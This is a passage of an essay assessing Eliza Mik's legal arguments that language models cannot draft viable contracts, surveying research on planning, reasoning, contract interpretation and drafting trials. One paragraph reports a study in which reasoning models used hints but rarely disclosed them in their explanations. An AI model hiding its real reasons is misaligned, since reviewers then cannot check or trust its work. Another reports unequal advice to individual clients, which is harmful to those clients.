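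The idea of giving AI legal personality has made little progress outside the academic literature. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, describe a debate that is still evolving with theories of personhood and advances in the technology. But in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. In the best-known attempt to use the idea in court, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for wrong refund information its website chatbot had given a customer, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable. *Property/Personhood and AI* warns of a similar moral hazard, in which a company that could put its liabilities into a separate AI "person" would have less reason to be careful.

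### The difficulties Mik accepts

In a 2019 lecture at the University of Queensland, Mik said that the legal problems of the person deploying a technology must be distinguished from those of the person dealing with it. Her dismissive remarks mostly concern the deployer's problems, though she has worried for years about those of the person on the other side.

Mik (2016), in *The Erosion of Autonomy in Online Consumer Transactions*, wrote that fears of computers dominating humans were generally premature, and that the real problem was technology helping some humans to dominate others. Online businesses decide which products a consumer sees first, how quickly a page loads and where the buttons go, and they test these choices on data from millions of earlier visits. Each influence may be slight, but together they can steer a person towards a purchase from the first search term onwards.

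Mik expected readers to object that this was nothing new, since shops have always arranged their shelves to sell more. She replied that a shop cannot rearrange itself for each customer when that customer is most vulnerable. She also warned that an "over-zealous recourse to analogy" can hide a problem by drawing attention to its familiar features. This warning is sound, but it also applies to comparisons between trading algorithms and vending machines.

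She then tested whether contract law could help a consumer who buys product X because the website made product Y hard to find. Duress requires an illegitimate threat and misrepresentation requires a false statement, and the website made neither. The consumer's belief that X was the best deal is not a mistake about the terms of the contract. Scholz later suggested undue influence as a possible defence for consumers facing algorithms that detect their weaknesses. Mik had already found that this doctrine normally requires either a relationship of trust or actual pressure, and thought courts were unlikely to extend it. Product X might even be reasonable value, in which case the bargain itself would not make a court suspicious.

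Mik therefore turned to regulation. She thought more disclosure would not help because consumers already ignore privacy policies and cookie notices. She wanted "actual prohibitions", and suggested adapting the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices, which bans some practices outright. The directive's weakness was that courts applying it imagined an "average consumer" who is well informed and observant, while businesses had detailed evidence of how real consumers behave.

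Everyday objects with computers inside them present a more practical difficulty. In *The disappearing computer*, Mik (2020) pointed out that the rules on consent and disclosure assume that people meet, write to each other or look at a website. If a household device can order goods but has no screen, keyboard or mouse, it is unclear where the seller should display the information the law requires and how the buyer can consent. Legal scholars had studied the purchase of such objects but had barely noticed the problems of buying things through them.

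Earlier editions of a textbook predicted that online contracts would soon need no chapter of their own. In her chapter for the third edition, *Contracts Formed Online and 'by' Computers*, Mik (2023) admits that the prediction was largely wrong. She says that people now use the Internet to socialise and watch films as well as to shop, and that contracts govern, or claim to govern, more and more of what they do there.

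## Is Mik right that language models cannot draft contracts?

Mik's legal argument against drafting contracts with language models is about what a contract is for, and it applies to any bad document, whether a person or a model wrote it. Her technical argument is about what the models can do, and some of it was already out of date when she published it.

In *Caveat Lector* (2024), Mik warned lawyers about LLMs in general. She told them to verify every sentence, and argued that without understanding words, LLMs "will remain unable" to use language, acquire knowledge or perform complex reasoning tasks. *Contractual Deepfakes* (January 2026) applies this argument to contracts. A contractual deepfake is a document that looks like a contract, and may bind the people who sign it, but does not suit their deal.

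### Enforceable but useless

Mik calls a contract viable if it fits the parties' transaction and complies with the applicable law, which is a higher standard than enforceability. Under the objective theory of contract, it makes no difference whether a lawyer or an LLM supplied the words. Mik therefore accepts that LLMs can produce enforceable contracts, but she doubts that the parties would want them.

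Her example is that delivery terms suitable for 100 tonnes of coconuts are unsuitable for an underwater cable. She doesn't give details, but an inspection deadline illustrates the problem. Coconuts rot, so a seller might insist that the buyer inspect them and report any defects within two days of unloading. After that, nobody could tell whether they had spoiled on the ship or in the buyer's warehouse. But a fault in a $10 million cable might show only when engineers have laid it and switched it on, weeks after unloading. If the contract has the same two-day deadline, the buyer may have to pay for a cable that does not work.

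A court can repair some mistakes by striking out an unlawful clause, correcting a document that misrecords what the parties agreed, or adding a term without which the contract would not work. But Mik points out that these remedies suit a contract with one or two errors. Judges will not write a new contract for the parties, so a document that needs too many repairs may leave them with no written contract. A clear but foolish term, such as the two-day deadline, can be worse than a garbled one, because judges assume that the parties chose their words deliberately.

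Programmers can run their code before they release it, but the parties to a contract usually discover its faults when they perform or dispute it, so the only check available beforehand is a careful reading. Mik's argument about cost follows from this. Law firms start from templates that experienced lawyers have already reviewed, and a second lawyer can concentrate on the changes. Nobody has reviewed a newly generated contract, so someone must check every line. If adapting and checking a template takes an hour, a model that writes a new contract in one minute saves time only if a lawyer can check the result in less than 59 minutes.

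This is a good argument against generating a contract from nothing, but a weaker one against using LLMs at all, because a lawyer can give the model the firm's template and ask it to mark its changes. Mik doubts that a model could select the right template, but the lawyer can do that. She also concedes that LLMs could generate viable contracts with unlimited time, computing power and expertise, so her position is closer to saying that the task isn't worth the trouble than that it is impossible.

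Whether drafting with a language model is worth the trouble depends on the alternative. Williams, in *Generative Contracts*, had GPT-4 write 13 kinds of simple contract, including a lease and a bill of sale, and judged them "often functional and enforceable". He was thinking of people like Alice and Bob, who want to complete a used-car sale without paying a lawyer hundreds of dollars. They have no law firm's template and might otherwise rely on a handshake. Mik would tell them to download a standard form, which is sensible for a car but less helpful if they have agreed on something unusual. Williams's test, which predates *Contractual Deepfakes*, does not refute her, since she already accepts that generated contracts can be enforceable.

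### Predicting words and understanding them

Each time an LLM adds a word, or part of a word, to a document, it first calculates the probability of every possible next word:

P(w_n | w_1, …, w_{n−1})

Here w_n is the next word, and w_1 to w_{n−1} are the words so far, including the user's request. After "The seller shall deliver the", a model might assign "goods" a probability of 60% and "cable" 1%. If the request describes the sale of a cable, the probability of "cable" might rise to 50%. The software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

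The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a word embedding, which it can use in calculations. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. In Mik's examples, "contract" is closer to "agreement" than to "ship", while "sign" may be close to both "contract" and "street". She objects that these relationships come from the training text, whereas a court wants to know what the words meant in one particular deal.

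But embeddings are only the start of the calculation. The model's attention mechanism, which Mik also describes, adjusts the numbers for each word according to the words around it, so "delivery" in a request about coconuts ends up with different numbers from "delivery" in a request about a cable. Mik's statement that embeddings are unrelated to the context in which the model is writing is true only of the initial numbers.

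Her deeper objection comes from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies without understanding a word. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus manages small talk well enough. When the remaining islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea!", but it cannot build one because it has never connected the words with objects. It also has nothing useful to offer when she needs help in an emergency.

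Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. Mik adds that text leaves out much of what everyone knows. Someone who writes that they bought groceries usually doesn't mention paying for them. A lawyer drafting a contract for coconuts relies on this sort of knowledge, for example that coconuts are perishable and that ships are slower than planes.

But the octopus had heard only two people's messages, while an LLM's training text may include shipping manuals and lawsuits over spoiled cargo. Mik replies that the amount of text makes no difference, though some philosophers and cognitive scientists think it might. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relationships with other concepts, and that LLMs probably capture important aspects of meaning. Mik cites their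 paper to support her claim that abstract words need associations with concepts, but does not mention that they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about LLMs. Many recent models also learn from images, which an argument about text alone does not cover.

*Contractual Deepfakes* admits in a footnote that "some controversies remain" about whether LLMs understand text. A client who needs a clause that suits the cable does not have to settle them. For that client, a lack of understanding matters if it makes the clause worse.

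### Planning, revising and reasoning

Mik also argues that because LLMs write word by word, they cannot plan ahead or revise what they have written. She infers from their lack of understanding that they cannot reason.

Ten months before Mik's paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence against the claim about planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". They found that activity corresponding to "rabbit", the last word of the second line, appeared before the model began that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". A model that produces one word at a time can therefore prepare for a later one. A couplet is much shorter than a contract, though, and the experiment does not show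 that a model can keep clause 4 consistent with clause 40.

Mik is right that an LLM cannot go back and change a word it has already written in a single pass. But a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, can try out several versions of a clause first. An agent, meaning an LLM connected to other software, can save a draft, reread it and replace a clause, much as it would edit computer code. It may still miss a contradiction or introduce a new one. Mik's worry about long, inconsistent documents is reasonable, but how serious the problem is now depends on how often such errors remain after editing.

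The abstract of *Contractual Deepfakes* states that LLMs "cannot reason", but the body makes the weaker claim that their reasoning is "brittle, task-specific and insufficient" for legal analysis. Mik's evidence includes 2024 tests of GPT-4 and of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. She also cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of models solving puzzles, two responses to it, and an October 2025 study of legal reasoning, which is closer to her subject.

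In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Nobody had proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

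The proof counts heavily against the claim that LLMs "cannot reason", and against the prediction in *Caveat Lector* that they would remain unable to perform complex reasoning tasks. It also undermines Mik's inference that a model cannot reason because it lacks understanding. If complex reasoning requires understanding, Claude must have some, and if it does not, the inference fails. The formula for predicting the next word does not support her inference either, because it describes what a model calculates but not how the model arrives at the answer.

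None of this makes Claude good at drafting contracts. A computer can check every step of a proof, but no program can certify that a delivery clause suits the sale of a cable. Competent lawyers may also prefer different contracts for the same deal, whereas mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof.

Mik does not consistently meet the standard of technical accuracy she sets for other scholars. She explains embeddings and attention more carefully than most legal writers would, but she writes that an LLM generates text until it reaches a preset word limit. In fact, it normally stops when it predicts an end-of-text marker. She also builds part of her conclusion into her definitions by reserving the word "drafting" for traditional methods and assuming that it requires reasoning and knowledge of the world.

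Later evidence also supports Mik's warning that a model may not give its real reason for choosing a clause. A reviewer may need that reason to evaluate an unusual clause. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2025 study in which researchers gave reasoning models hints and then read their explanations. In most settings, when the models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

### Recovering a hidden term

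Mik criticizes Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman by name. They argued in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that language models could help courts interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which Mik cites with approval, but their objection differs from hers. They argued that even if a model understood every word, no experiment could show whether its interpretation was correct, because there is no agreed set of right answers to compare it with.

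Arbel and Hoffman designed *Generative Gap Filling* to answer this objection. They took three signed contracts from American court records and hid one negotiated term in each. They then described a dispute that depended on the hidden term and asked people and language models to choose among four possible outcomes. The original contract supplied the right answer. They tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, running each model 20 times.

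The public chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the models 88%. A follow-up question tested a detail of the hidden term. About 26% of the human readers answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% of the model runs. Someone guessing would have answered both correctly about 6% of the time.

One contract was between a tea company and its bottle supplier. The company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden term let the supplier charge for bottles it had made in response to a forecast. Lawyers did worse than the public here because many assumed that only a signed order would count. The models did no better than the public. In all 84 runs where the models correctly answered that the company had to pay, they got the follow-up question about price wrong, usually choosing the price stated near the beginning of the contract.

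If Mik is right that LLMs favour common word patterns, they should do best on standard terms, and they did when Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026. The models were right 87% of the time overall, but they scored 98% on promissory notes, which are highly standardised, and 61% on indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a usual market or legal rule, so asking a second model to check the first may be less useful than it sounds.

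But common patterns do not explain all of the models' accuracy. Where the hidden term reversed the usual rule, the models scored about 60%, whereas a model that merely repeated standard language would have scored close to zero. When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only each contract's title, the models' accuracy on the three original contracts fell from 88% to 68%. On the least typical, a rapper's booking agreement, it fell almost to the level of guessing. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models changed many of their answers, though not as many as they should have.

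The experiment partly answers Grimmelmann and his co-authors. It supplies a correct answer about what the parties wrote, but a court may give that text a different legal effect.

This is weaker evidence about drafting, because the models were given a nearly complete contract written by people who had already decided what mattered. Someone drafting a new contract has to work out which problems might arise, decide how to protect the client, and make the clauses consistent. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman concedes that "recognition is easier than drafting". In a separate test on 145 agreements, he and Arbel had models write the missing provision. Another model judged 61% of the reconstructions accurate, compared with 53% when the models had seen only a description of the dispute. This test measured whether the models could recover the parties' choice, not whether that choice was a good one.

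### Trials of drafting

Trials with law students address Mik's question more directly. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned students to complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, but it made the students much faster. Drafting a contract was one of the tasks they finished much faster, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Profs. Daniel Schwarcz, Amy Monahan, and Jon Choi* (2023).

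Mik cites a later trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), and says that the benefits of AI in the trial did not appear to extend to contract drafting. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each of 127 students completed six tasks: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that gives a language model access to legal sources. Contract drafting was one of the six tasks, and the trial found productivity gains on five, which is consistent with Mik's account.

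This result gives her only limited support. Only about 42 students would have drafted the contract under each condition, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested whether AI improved on students working alone, and a tool can fail to do that and still produce an acceptable draft. Both AI tools dated from 2024. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gain in writing memos will carry over to contracts.

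Mik thinks it is unclear how anyone would measure an improvement in drafting. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) offers one method, scoring models on 22 types of clause against a list of 34 ways a clause can fail. A privacy clause, for example, might sound professional but confuse the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data with those of a contractor that handles it. Scoring individual clauses can reveal such errors, but it cannot show that a whole contract suits a particular deal. The four models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Nano, are small and inexpensive.

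The best-known figures on legal hallucinations, in which a model states something false as though it were true, are for legal research. Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinated 58% to 88% of the time when asked verifiable questions about American federal cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Mik cites, found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial tools that search legal sources before answering. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and contracts rarely cite cases. The figures are a good reason to check any legal rule a draft relies on, but they do not measure how often a current model writes a bad clause.

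Checking the draft will not catch every problem. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student note published in the *Southern California Law Review* in January 2026, shares many of Mik's doubts about accuracy. Its author asked ChatGPT to help different fictitious clients negotiate a standard commercial lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often and suggested smaller changes for individuals than for companies or nonprofit organisations. A lawyer who read only the advice to an individual could find every sentence reasonable and not notice that a company would have received better advice.
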